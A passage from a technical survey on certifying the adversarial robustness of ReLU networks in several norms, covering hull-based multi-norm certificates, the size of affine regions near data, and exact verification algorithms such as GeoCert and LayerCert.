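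At (1.3, 2.2), the region boundary is 0.3 away in every norm, and d_D is 0.35 in L1 and 0.28 in L-infinity. The local certificates are therefore 0.3 in L1 and 0.28 in L-infinity, and the formula gives an L2 radius of 0.299. This bound is valid because the true L2 radius is 0.361. The false value of 0.393 came from using the true L1 radius, 0.5, which extends beyond the region.

The theorem extends guarantees in L1 and L-infinity to infinitely many norms, which gives a reason to train for only those two. It does not improve on a direct L2 calculation, because the proof shows that the smaller of d_B and d_D in L2 is always at least the hull radius, and the same gradients give both the direct certificate and the hull radius. At (1.3, 2.2), the direct certificate is 0.3.

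The distances in the formula must also be measured without restricting the input to a box. Suppose that x = (0.7, 1), the margin is 3x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, and both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1. Within this box, the distances from x to the tie are 1.0 in L1 and 0.6 in L-infinity. The formula would then give an L2 radius of 0.832, which is too large because the true L2 distance within the box is 0.762. With the unrestricted distances, 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.759, which is safely below the true distance.

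### Training for both norms at once

Croce and Hein use the theorem to extend the single-norm regularizer, MMR. Their version, MMR-Universal, adds one copy of the penalty for each of the two extreme norms:

MMR-Universal(x) = λ₁ MMR₁(x) + λ∞ MMR∞(x).

MMR₁ measures distances in L1 and MMR∞ in L-infinity, each with its own threshold. There is no L2 term, because pushing the hyperplanes away in the two extreme norms also pushes them away in L2.

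During training, the number of region boundaries in the penalty fell from 20% of the hidden units to 5%. The best thresholds were usually one to two times the perturbation sizes used for testing. The L-infinity weight λ∞ was four to thirteen times as large as λ₁, depending on the dataset.

Croce and Hein chose the test sizes so that no ball contains another and the L2 size is slightly below the value the hull formula predicts.

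| Dataset | L1 size | L-infinity size | L2 size tested | L2 size from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Attacks on normally trained networks in L1 and L-infinity tested whether the two norms pose different problems. On all four datasets, no adversarial example from one attack lay inside the other attack's ball.

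The networks have the same small convolutional design as those in the single-norm experiments, where almost no radius was exact. The certified errors below come from Wong and Kolter's relaxation rather than the local theorem, supplemented for L-infinity by a mixed-integer solver limited to two minutes per image. Certified error is the share of the first 1,000 test images that are misclassified or that the verifier cannot prove safe. The table compares MMR-Universal with networks trained for a single norm using Wong and Kolter's method.

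| Dataset | Training | Clean error | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wong–Kolter, L-infinity | 1.21% | 100% | 100% | 4.4% | 100% |
| | Wong–Kolter, L2 | 1.11% | 100% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 100% |
| | MMR-Universal | 3.04% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wong–Kolter, L-infinity | 21.73% | 100% | 99.2% | 32.4% | 100% |
| | Wong–Kolter, L2 | 13.08% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
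| | MMR-Universal | 18.57% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| Traffic signs | Wong–Kolter, L-infinity | 15.57% | 100% | 77.7% | 36.6% | 100% |
| | Wong–Kolter, L2 | 14.35% | 100% | 35.3% | 63.0% | 100% |
| | MMR-Universal | 15.98% | 51.5% | 34.6% | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wong–Kolter, L-infinity | 38.91% | 100% | 66.1% | 48.0% | 100% |
| | Wong–Kolter, L2 | 40.24% | 100% | 49.3% | 54.7% | 100% |
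| | MMR-Universal | 46.96% | 63.4% | 53.6% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

MMR-Universal has by far the lowest certified error on the union, but it usually does worse in a given norm than a network trained for that norm. It is also less accurate on unmodified images, misclassifying 47% of them on CIFAR-10, twice as many as plain training. Networks trained with the original regularizer for L2 alone had lower certified error on the union than Wong and Kolter's networks on traffic signs (80.9%) and CIFAR-10 (98.0%), though still far higher than MMR-Universal's.

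A certified error of 100% means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any image, but the network may still be robust. On MNIST, attacks in all three norms together found errors on only 4.8% of images for the network trained by Wong and Kolter's method in L-infinity, compared with 12.4% for MMR-Universal, so the first network may well be more robust even though it could not be certified. Certification is difficult partly because the mixed-integer solver is practical only in L-infinity, which leaves L1 and L2 to the looser method. The comparison is conclusive on traffic signs, where MMR-Universal's certified error of 52.4% is below the error that attacks caused in every network trained for one norm (57.6% or more).

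Adversarial training in one norm does not replace the penalty term for that norm. On MNIST, the L1 regularizer combined with L-infinity adversarial training gave a certified error of 15.7% in L1 but 100% in L-infinity. The L-infinity regularizer combined with L1 adversarial training gave 30.2% in L-infinity and 100% in both L1 and L2. Croce and Hein also tried a larger architecture and reported no significant improvement.

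### The hull as a rule of thumb beyond one region

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, apply the hull formula to much larger networks, where it is not guaranteed to hold. The usual test radii on CIFAR-10 are 12 in L1, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The hull formula gives an L2 radius of 0.618 from the L1 and L-infinity values, which exceeds the 0.5 used in tests, while the union gives only 0.219. They conjecture that the hull value holds at least approximately for ReLU networks, and therefore train only on L1 and L-infinity attacks.

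To test the conjecture, they fine-tuned one network with several pairs of L1 and L-infinity sizes. All the pairs had the same hull prediction of about 0.62, but their union predictions ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks had similar L2 robustness under attack, which is consistent with the hull formula. This is good evidence for a training heuristic but not a guarantee, because the hull prediction can be false for a particular input, as it is in the two-unit network.

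Leaving out the L2 attack also saves time. Fine-tuning took 160 seconds per epoch, against 466 for a method that runs all three attacks and trains on the worst. Both reached 42.2% accuracy under attacks from the union, and the best fine-tuned network reached 51.2%. No one has certified these accuracies, and the 2021 paper describes the earlier provable method as limited to small networks and relatively small radii.

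### Later certificates for several norms

Later methods mostly certify each norm separately, so they do not need large affine regions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The resulting certificate holds only with high probability. Gaussian noise works best for L2 and uniform noise for L1, so they run both and, if the two votes agree, keep the larger radius in each norm. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average L1 radius of one model from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the L2 radius at 0.742. The combined classifier may abstain on perturbations whose size falls between the two radii for a norm, because only one of the votes is guaranteed to keep its class. The method does not cover L-infinity.

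*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) has the strongest deterministic results. Its method, CURE, finds adversarial examples in L2 and L-infinity, bounds the network's outputs over a small box around each one, and trains on those bounds. A further term encourages the bounds for the two norms to have similar distributions. A separate verifier then certifies the trained network in L1, L2 and L-infinity. Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first multi-norm certified training framework, but MMR-Universal had already trained for several norms and certified their union in 2019. The CURE experiments do not include MMR-Universal.

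| Dataset | L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes | Union certified accuracy, trained for L-infinity only | Union certified accuracy, CURE from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | 2, 1, 0.3 | 38.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 3.5% | 26.3% |

The first row uses the same L1 and L-infinity sizes as the MMR-Universal experiment and a larger L2 size, yet the certified error fell from 20.8% to 2.5%. The network is deeper and the verifier stronger, so the training method accounts for only part of the improvement. At the smaller CIFAR-10 sizes, training for L-infinity alone is almost as good, because nearly every image certified in that norm is also certified in the other two. Multi-norm training matters much more at the larger sizes, but the guarantees are still weak. Fine-tuning an L-infinity network with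 CURE raised the union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.3%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell to 40.2%.

CURE trains on L2 and L-infinity rather than L1 and L-infinity. Jiang and colleagues explain that L1 certification has looser bounds, requires more computation and has less mature software. The hull formula can't certify the other norms for these networks, because their certified balls may cross many affine regions. The union formula remains valid, but for the first MNIST setting it gives an L2 radius of 0.105, far below the 0.5 that the verifier proves directly.

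Some verification methods from 2026 still obtain L-infinity guarantees by converting L2 ones. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this because its method mainly estimates how fast the network can change in L2. An L2 certificate must have a radius of at least ε√d to cover every L-infinity perturbation of size ε in d dimensions, which is 2.8 when each of 784 pixels can change by 0.1. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies this conversion to detectors of network attacks and finds that its certificates cover a small L-infinity budget for many samples but not for all. A direct L-infinity certificate for its type of noise remains an open problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies in L-infinity, but describes the radii as inherently small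 because of theoretical limits. The hull theorem does not help here, since it needs an L-infinity certificate to begin with.

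## How large affine regions are around data in trained networks

The local certificate can never exceed d_B, the distance to the nearest point where a ReLU changes state. After ordinary training, d_B almost always determines the certificate. In the experiments of Croce and colleagues, two class scores tied before any ReLU changed state for at most about 1% of images. This is mainly because d_B is a minimum over all hidden units. Most units may be far from switching at a typical input, but in a large network at least one is usually close.

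### Why d_B shrinks as a network grows

Suppose the distances from an input to the N units' boundaries are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each distance averages 0.5. The probability that all N distances exceed t is (1 − t)^N, so the smallest distance averages 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 units, this is about 0.001, or about 1/500 of the average distance to a single boundary.

For large N, only the density of the distances near zero matters. If that density is g, a given unit switches within a small distance t with probability of about gt, so

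P(d_B > t) ≈ (1 − gt)^N ≈ exp(−Ngt), and the mean of d_B is about 1/(Ng).

The hyperplane distance d_D is a minimum over only K − 1 competing classes, so adding hidden units does not shrink it in this way. The exact case requires all N units to be at least as far away as the nearest decision hyperplane, which has probability exp(−Ng·d_D). If d_D is five times the mean of d_B, this probability is about 0.7%. Doubling N at the same d_D squares it, giving about 0.005%.

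The mean of d_B has a lower bound that holds even when units are dependent, as they are in real networks. The probability that at least one unit switches within distance t is at most the sum of the units' separate probabilities. If each of these N probabilities is at most gt, the mean of d_B is at least 1/(2Ng). Dependence between units can make d_B larger than the independent estimate. For example, if all units share one hyperplane, adding more of them doesn't reduce d_B.

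### Hanin and Rolnick's theorem and measurements

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, show that d_B does not shrink exponentially on average in randomly initialised networks, even though the number of affine regions can grow exponentially with network size. The average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to N. Exponential counts require carefully arranged weights. One known construction uses 3n + 4 units to produce a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the teeth.

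Their result on distances starts from the total size of the region boundaries, which in two dimensions is their length per unit of area. This also grows in proportion to N. The points within ε of a boundary therefore fill a share of the space roughly proportional to Nε, and most points lie outside that layer if ε is a small enough constant divided by N. For a random point in the unit cube and a ReLU network, this gives

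mean distance to a boundary ≥ c / (C_bias · C_grad · N),

where c is a positive constant, C_bias is the highest probability density of any bias, and C_grad bounds the average length of a unit's gradient. (For activations with several breakpoints, the printed formula has the number of breakpoints in the numerator, but it belongs in the denominator. For ReLU the number is 1.)

The theorem gives only a lower bound, so it does not prove that boundaries are close. The bound is loose for the networks that Hanin and Rolnick tested, whose initial biases had a standard deviation of 0.001. The density of these biases peaks at about 400, so the guaranteed distance is hundreds of times smaller than 1/N.

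The measured distances are much larger than the guarantee but follow the same scaling. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and computed the L2 distance to the nearest boundary from 10,000 random points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance at each pixel as the training images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Results were similar for training and test images.

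For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, this range is 0.002 to 0.008. Extrapolating to 1,024 units in total gives 0.0004 to 0.0015. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one grey level in one pixel, which has size 0.0039. A local certificate of average size for a 1,024-unit network would therefore cover no other 8-bit image, which fits the judgement of Liu and colleagues that single-region bounds are trivial in practice. However, the constant in front of 1/N depends on training. Croce and colleagues' region penalty gave a one-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units an average single-region bound of 0.22, more than a hundred times the upper end of the extrapolated range.

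During training, the average distance rose quickly, then fell more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network may first learn simple patterns, which need only large regions, and later fit individual examples with smaller ones.

In a network with four layers of 16 units, the distances also varied across points by many orders of magnitude, and their distribution changed little during training. Therefore, even when the average distance is small, some inputs have a useful local certificate, while others have almost none.

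### Regions in small balls around images

We cannot tell from d_B alone how many regions lie near an input. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number that meet an L2 ball of radius r around the input. Their algorithm bounds, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation can move within the ball. If C pre-activations might change sign, the ball meets at most 2^C regions.

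When C is zero, the ball contains a single region. The algorithm's test then reduces to the ordinary distance formula for every unit, so C is zero exactly when d_B is larger than r. For larger C, the bound can far exceed the true number of regions, because many combinations of unit states may never occur.

Zhu and colleagues tested small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4. To limit the computation, they averaged the MNIST images down to 6 × 6 pixels. They used a radius of r = 0.4 and compared 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. One random set drew each pixel from its range in the training images, and the other drew from the full range of 0 to 255. If the digit images were also on the 0 to 255 scale, the radius was less than half a grey level.

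Over 20 epochs, the average bound fell and then rose, while the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. The number of training images with only one region in their ball almost always kept growing until the network converged. The average bound can rise while this number grows because a few images with a large C dominate the average of 2^C.

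Zhu and colleagues report that balls around training images tend to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. Hanin and Rolnick found no such difference in distance, possibly because their random points matched the brightness and contrast of real images. Images of uniform noise are often brighter than digits, which can produce larger pre-activations and put units further from switching. An upper bound on the number of regions is also weaker evidence than a measured distance.

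### The simplex certificate on MNIST

Singla and Feizi's simplex certificate is the smaller of d_B and d_D in L2, so the same scaling limits it. They tested it on two MNIST networks. The first has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and decides whether a digit is at least 5. The second has hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units and recognises all ten digits.

On the first network, they compared the simplex certificate with a second certificate of their own that covers all activation patterns at once. For each competing class, the second certificate divides the smallest absolute margin that any pattern could give at the input by an upper bound on the length of the margin gradient. The simplex certificate was significantly larger in every example, even though it stops at the first region boundary.

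The all-pattern certificate is probably easy to beat. To make it computable, Singla and Feizi let each unit be partly on, with any value between 0 and 1. The certificate is zero if some mixture of these values cancels the margin, and with 1,024 units to adjust, such a mixture probably often exists.

They also compared the simplex certificate with upper bounds from two attacks. In some examples on the second network, the certificate was close to the better attack's upper bound. Since the certificate never exceeds d_B, the nearest tie between classes is at most slightly further from these inputs than the nearest region boundary.

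### Counting every region in a box

AffineLens, a 2026 tool from Wei and colleagues, counts the regions in input space exactly instead of bounding their number. It starts in one region of a chosen box, uses linear programs to find which hyperplanes cross it, and moves through shared faces until it has visited every region. The counts below are for networks with one hidden layer, trained on synthetic data, in a box where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1.

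| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

With five inputs, increasing the number of units from 16 to 64 gives about 800 times as many regions. The extra boundaries divide the space in five directions, so the width of the regions shrinks by a much smaller factor. A cube with the average volume of a region has a side of 0.41 with 16 units and 0.11 with 64, a reduction by a factor of 3.8. With two, three and four inputs, the factors are 4.2, 3.7 and 3.9. Region width therefore falls roughly as 1/N, like the distances that Hanin and Rolnick measured.

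This agreement concerns typical widths over the whole box. Wei and colleagues do not report d_B. The distance from a data point to the nearest boundary can be much smaller than the width of its region.

Architecture and training time also affect the number of regions. In a network with four residual connections and two inputs, the count grew from 5,658 after 100 epochs to 21,263 after 5,000. Without the connections, the count grew from 3,796 to 7,026. The late increase is consistent with the shrinking distances in the MNIST experiments.

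Enumerating regions is impractical for whole images because, in the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues show only two-dimensional views, in which convolutional networks tend to have more regular, grid-like regions than fully connected ones. Computing d_B at one image remains practical because it needs only the hyperplanes of the region containing that image.

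### Massive activations and boundaries that move away

The fall in d_B late in training may not be permanent. In 2024, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk reported that if training continues long after test accuracy has levelled off, region boundaries can move away from the data again while robustness to attacks improves. They called this region migration. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects this migration to massive activations, a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest.

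Their measure, local complexity, counts the units in the network that are on at some points around an input and off at others. They choose the points by taking a step of size r forwards and backwards along each of 12 perpendicular directions, which gives 24 points. For language models, the points surround the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text. The step size r is 0.001 or 0.005, depending on the architecture.

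A positive count proves that some unit changes state within r of the input, but d_B can be less than r even when the count is zero, because 12 directions cover little of a 784-dimensional space. If the directions are random, the largest component of a unit's gradient along any of them is typically about 7% of the gradient's length, so a boundary must be much closer than r to be counted.

To test whether massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They used ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, and two small language models, Pythia 160M and a GPT trained on Shakespeare.

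| Model | Activations set to zero | Local complexity | Predictions unchanged under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 47.55 | 39.84% | 71.88% |
| | Largest 4 | 61.97 | 21.88% | 59.38% |
| | Random 4 | 47.20 | 38.75% | 71.72% |
| GPT | None | 11.65 | 59.38% | 63.48% |
| | Largest 4 | 43.09 | 1.95% | 25.98% |
| | Random 4 | 11.62 | 57.30% | 63.67% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 2,483 | 6.64% | 41.21% |
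| | Largest 6 | 3,256 | 0.98% | 21.09% |
| | Random 6 | 2,518 | 6.05% | 40.55% |

Removing the largest activations raises local complexity in all three models, which supports the claim that these activations keep units away from switching. The link to robustness is less certain, because removing them also lowers ordinary accuracy. Even in the intact ViT Tiny, an average of about 48 units change state within 0.005 of an image. These models are transformers, which are not piecewise affine, so the margin formula would not be exact even if no unit switched.

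The theoretical argument mostly concerns distances in a hidden layer. For a unit with weights w and bias b that receives the hidden vector h, Fahradyan and colleagues consider |⟨w, h⟩ + b| / ‖w‖₂, which is the distance h must move, whereas d_B is the distance the original input must move. If an earlier layer multiplied h by ten and b were zero, the hidden distance would grow tenfold. The pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input would also grow tenfold, so the input distance would not change.

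A massive activation that stays nearly constant around an input can increase both distances because, like a large bias, it raises the pre-activation without making it more sensitive to the input. Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations in a fully connected MNIST network occur in the same positions for images of the same class, which is consistent with this explanation.

One of their theorems uses distances in the hidden layers to show that a fully connected ReLU network with residual connections is affine on a ball of radius δ around an input. Every boundary in layer ℓ must be more than (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ from the vector entering that layer, where α is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. With α = 1 and 12 layers, the boundaries in the last layer must be more than 2,048δ away.

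The theorem also requires one very large entry in the input vector and a sufficiently large weight on that entry in every unit. If a unit has 200 weights of equal size, the entry must be more than 14 times the length of the vector of the other entries. Ordinary images have no such entry, so Fahradyan and colleagues apply the theorem from the layer where the massive activation first appears. The ball then lies in that hidden layer, and converting its radius into a distance between images requires a further bound on the earlier layers.

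### When a nearby boundary matters

A prediction can be robust even when d_B is small, because the affine function can stay the same across a boundary, and more often changes only slightly. In a network with one hidden layer, let a_i be the weight of unit i in the margin and v_i the gradient of its pre-activation. When the unit switches, the margin gradient changes by a_i v_i. The margin is continuous, so the affine formula from the original region is still correct at the boundary, and its error grows only gradually beyond it.

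The effect of crossing a region boundary depends on which unit switches. In the two-unit network from earlier, crossing x₁ = 1 changes the gradient of f₂ from (1, 1) to (4, 1), which brings the nearest tie much closer. In a wide network, one unit usually contributes a much smaller share of the margin.

Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, each with a gradient of length 1 and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 in the margin. If the distances to their boundaries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d_B is about 0.001. If half the units are on and their gradients point in unrelated directions, the margin gradient has a length of about 2.2, so with a margin of 2, d_D is about 0.9.

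Within 0.01 of the input, about ten units can switch. Each switch changes the margin by less than 0.001 relative to the affine formula, and the formula's value falls by at most 0.022. The margin therefore stays above 1.96, although the ball's radius is ten times the local certificate.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for larger balls. Within L2 distance ρ, the margin is at least

m(x) − ‖w‖₂ρ − Σ |a_i| max(0, ‖v_i‖₂ρ − |t_i|),

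where w is the margin gradient, t_i is the pre-activation of unit i at x, and the sum runs over all hidden units. In the example, the sum is about 50ρ², and the bound stays positive up to ρ ≈ 0.18, about 180 times d_B. The calculation uses the outgoing weights of units that are off at x, which do not affect the current region's scores or gradients. In deeper networks the formula needs further bounds, because a unit that switches in one layer also changes the gradients of the units in later layers.

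## Continuing past the region boundary: neighbour search and relaxation

Certifying a radius larger than d_B, the distance to the nearest region boundary, requires information about the scores on the other side. A search computes these scores exactly by working through the neighbouring regions in order of distance. A relaxation bounds the class margins over a whole ball without listing its regions. It is much faster, but the radius it certifies is usually smaller than the true one.

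### Opening a few neighbours

Croce and colleagues extend their certificate by crossing the nearest boundaries one at a time. They keep a lower bound l, which starts at d_B, and an upper bound u, the distance to the nearest tie found so far. Crossing a boundary flips one ReLU, so they change one entry of a diagonal matrix and recompute the affine formulas. If the new region contains a nearer tie, they lower u to its distance. They then add the new region's boundaries to the list of those still to cross and raise l to the next distance on the list. Once l exceeds u, the radius is exactly u.

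The paper's search stops after five neighbours. The table gives average L2 bounds for networks trained with the paper's regularizer, next to Wong and Kolter's relaxation bound.

| Network | One region | Up to five neighbours | Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, ten layers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
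| Traffic signs, one layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, ten layers | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Searching the neighbours closes more than half of the gap to the relaxation bound on Fashion-MNIST, but less than a sixth on MNIST. Five crossings can raise l only as far as the sixth boundary on the list. The regularizer probably keeps that gain small, because it pushes the nearest 20 or so hyperplanes towards the same threshold, leaving many at similar distances.

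### GeoCert: facets in order of distance

Jordan and colleagues remove the limit of five. Their algorithm, GeoCert, works with facets, the flat pieces that make up the surface of a region. Behind most facets lies a neighbouring region, in which one ReLU has the opposite state. On a decision facet, the predicted class ties with another class. GeoCert keeps the facets in a priority queue, a list from which it always removes, or pops, the nearest one:

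1. Compute the distance from x to each facet of its region, and put the facets in the queue.
2. Pop the nearest facet.
3. If it is a decision facet, stop. Its distance is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, open the region behind it, add that region's facets to the queue, and return to step 2.

The search takes three pops on the earlier two-unit network, with f₁ = 3 and f₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1), starting from the input (0.5, 0.5) in L2. Each region's label gives the states of the two units.

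| Facet popped | Distance | Region opened | Facets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0 | on, off | x₁ = 1 at 0.5; x₁ + x₂ = 0 at 0.707; tie x₁ + x₂ = 3 at 1.581 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | on, on | tie 4x₁ + x₂ = 6 at 0.849; x₁ + x₂ = 0 at 1.581 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0.707 | off, off | x₁ = 1 at 1.581 |
| Tie 4x₁ + x₂ = 6 | 0.849 | None (stop) | None |

Each distance popped from the queue is a certified lower bound, so the certificate grows from 0.5 to 0.707 and then to the exact radius, 0.849. The tie at 0.849 enters the queue after the first crossing, but it is then only an upper bound, because the region behind x₁ + x₂ = 0 is nearer and might contain a closer tie. The search finds no closer tie there, and it never opens the fourth region because that region is 1.581 away.

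This order ensures that the first decision facet GeoCert pops is the nearest one. If z is any point in an unopened region, the straight segment from x to z starts in an opened region, so it must leave the opened regions through some facet still in the queue, at a point no further from x than z. So no unopened region is nearer to x than the facet at the front of the queue. Any tie nearer than the popped decision facet would therefore have to lie in an opened region, and GeoCert would already have popped the decision facet containing it.

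Step 4 relies on the regions forming a polyhedral complex, meaning that any two regions that touch meet in a complete face of both. Each facet therefore has at most one region behind it, whereas a facet in a general collection of polytopes may border many of them. Jordan and colleagues construct k slabs in n dimensions, each with only two flat sides, whose union has a surface of at least order k^(n−1) convex pieces. For a complex, the number of pieces is at most the total number of inequalities that define the regions.

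ReLU networks have this structure because they are continuous. A second-layer boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer boundary, but its pieces on the two sides still meet. The same holds for the set where two classes tie. In the example, the tie line bends at x₁ = 1, and its two pieces meet at (1, 2).

### Why facets need an optimisation problem

In the starting region, the closed-form distance to each hyperplane is enough, because the nearest hyperplane always touches the region at the point closest to x. That argument requires x to be inside the region, so it fails for every region opened later. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is 0.707 from the input, but the part that borders the region with both units on starts at (1, −1), which is 1.581 away.

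GeoCert finds the distance to a facet by minimising ‖z − x‖_p over the points z that satisfy the equation of the facet's hyperplane and the inequalities of all the other units. This is a linear program for L1 and L-infinity and a quadratic program for L2. A region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs, and each facet may need its own program.

Jordan and colleagues avoid many of these programs with an upper bound U on the radius, which can come from an attack or from a decision facet already in the queue. They can ignore any hyperplane that does not intersect the ball of radius U, and any ReLU that cannot change state inside the ball.

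They also reduce the number of regions by changing the order of the queue. Instead of ranking a point z by its distance alone, they use

‖z − x‖_p + min over s of m_s(z) / L_s,

where L_s is an upper bound on the dual norm of the margin gradient against class s. The added term is a lower bound on the distance from z to a tie. At a tie it is zero, so the search still returns the correct radius.

In the example, the steepest gradient has length √17, so L is about 4.12. The facet x₁ = 1 now gets the value 0.849, and x₁ + x₂ = 0 gets 1.435, because the margin there is still 3. GeoCert opens the region behind x₁ = 1, pops the tie at 0.849 and stops after two regions instead of three. On ten-class MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 20 units, the new order reduced the average number of regions from 90.3 to 27.5. Both averages are far below the 2⁴⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

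GeoCert was slower than a mixed-integer solver. Jordan and colleagues tested both on 128 images, using two small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. Across both networks and both norms tested, GeoCert took between 1.2 and 5.9 times as long as the solver. On the network with two layers of 20 units, the average L2 radius was 1.607. GeoCert took 21.9 seconds per image and the solver took 5.8. Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient, gave a lower bound of 1.319 on the radius in about 0.01 seconds.

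GeoCert has the advantage of giving a useful answer even when time runs out. On a network with three layers of 20 units, neither method finished within five minutes. In that time, GeoCert proved L2 radii between 1.36 and 2.50 for five randomly chosen images, while the solver proved radii of 1.0 or 2.0. Part of this difference arises because the solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

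GeoCert's exact radii also provided a check on attacks. Its smallest perturbations were on average 31.6% shorter in L2 norm than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### LayerCert: searching one layer at a time

GeoCert treats the regions as a general polyhedral complex, whereas *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses the fact that the network builds them layer by layer. The first layer cuts the input space with complete hyperplanes, and each later layer cuts every existing piece again. The regions therefore form a hierarchy, in which each first-layer region contains all the smaller regions that later layers make from it.

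LayerCert keeps partly specified regions in its queue. When it pops a region defined by the first l layers, it adds the neighbours that differ in one unit of layer l. It also adds the region from the next level down that contains the popped region's nearest point to x. It looks for ties only in regions where every layer is fixed.

LayerCert saves work because many small regions share the same first-layer boundary. GeoCert may compute the distance to that boundary separately from each of them, while LayerCert computes it once for the large region. A program for an early layer also has fewer constraints, since it leaves out all later units. Lim and colleagues prove that, when both algorithms order regions by distance, each program in LayerCert can be matched to its own program in GeoCert, which has at least the same constraints. The proof assumes that no region is exactly as far away as the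 nearest tie.

Even with one hidden layer, LayerCert does slightly less computation than GeoCert. In the two-unit example, GeoCert reaches the fourth region from two sides and computes its distance of 1.581 twice. LayerCert computes it only once, because it marks a region as seen after the first calculation.

The hierarchy also lets the search discard many regions at once. If bounds on the scores show that a large region contains no tie within the search radius, LayerCert skips everything inside it. Given a linear lower bound on the margin, any tie must lie in the half-space where that bound is zero or negative, so the search can start from the nearest point of that half-space instead of from x.

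Lim and colleagues compared the algorithms on 12 networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using 100 images, a target L-infinity radius of 0.3 and a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks. "With bounds" means LayerCert uses both aids just described.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert: programs | GeoCert: seconds | LayerCert with bounds: programs | LayerCert with bounds: seconds |
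|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 3,298 | 212 | 613 | 22.6 |
| 5 × 20 | 82 | 9.5 | 30 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 50 | 1,740 | 253 | 378 | 24.2 |
| 4 × 50 | 815 | 336 | 422 | 53.8 |

Across all 12 networks, LayerCert with bounds was 2.6 to 10.4 times as fast as plain GeoCert, and 1.9 to 6.5 times as fast as GeoCert with the improved queue order. These averages count a timeout as 1,800 seconds, so they understate the slowest cases. A network's size predicts its difficulty poorly. For example, the network with five layers of 20 units needed far fewer programs than the one with three.

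For L2, with a target radius of 3, some speed-ups were much larger, but Lim and colleagues warn that their usual solvers often failed on the quadratic programs and they had to fall back on a slower one. The number of programs is a fairer measure than running time, and it fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

### Fast geometric projections: back to the closed form

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* drops the optimisation problems. It checks whether the class can change within a fixed radius ε, measuring every distance to the complete hyperplane with the margin formula or its equivalent for ReLU boundaries. Since a facet is never nearer than its hyperplane, the search cannot miss a region that the ball reaches, but it can enter regions outside the ball and even consider activation patterns that no input has.

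If a decision hyperplane lies within ε, the method runs the network at the nearest point on it. A tie or a change of class there proves that the input is not robust at ε. If the class is unchanged, the true tie may be elsewhere in the ball or may not exist, so the method returns "unknown". If the queue empties and the method has found no decision hyperplane within ε, the input is robust.

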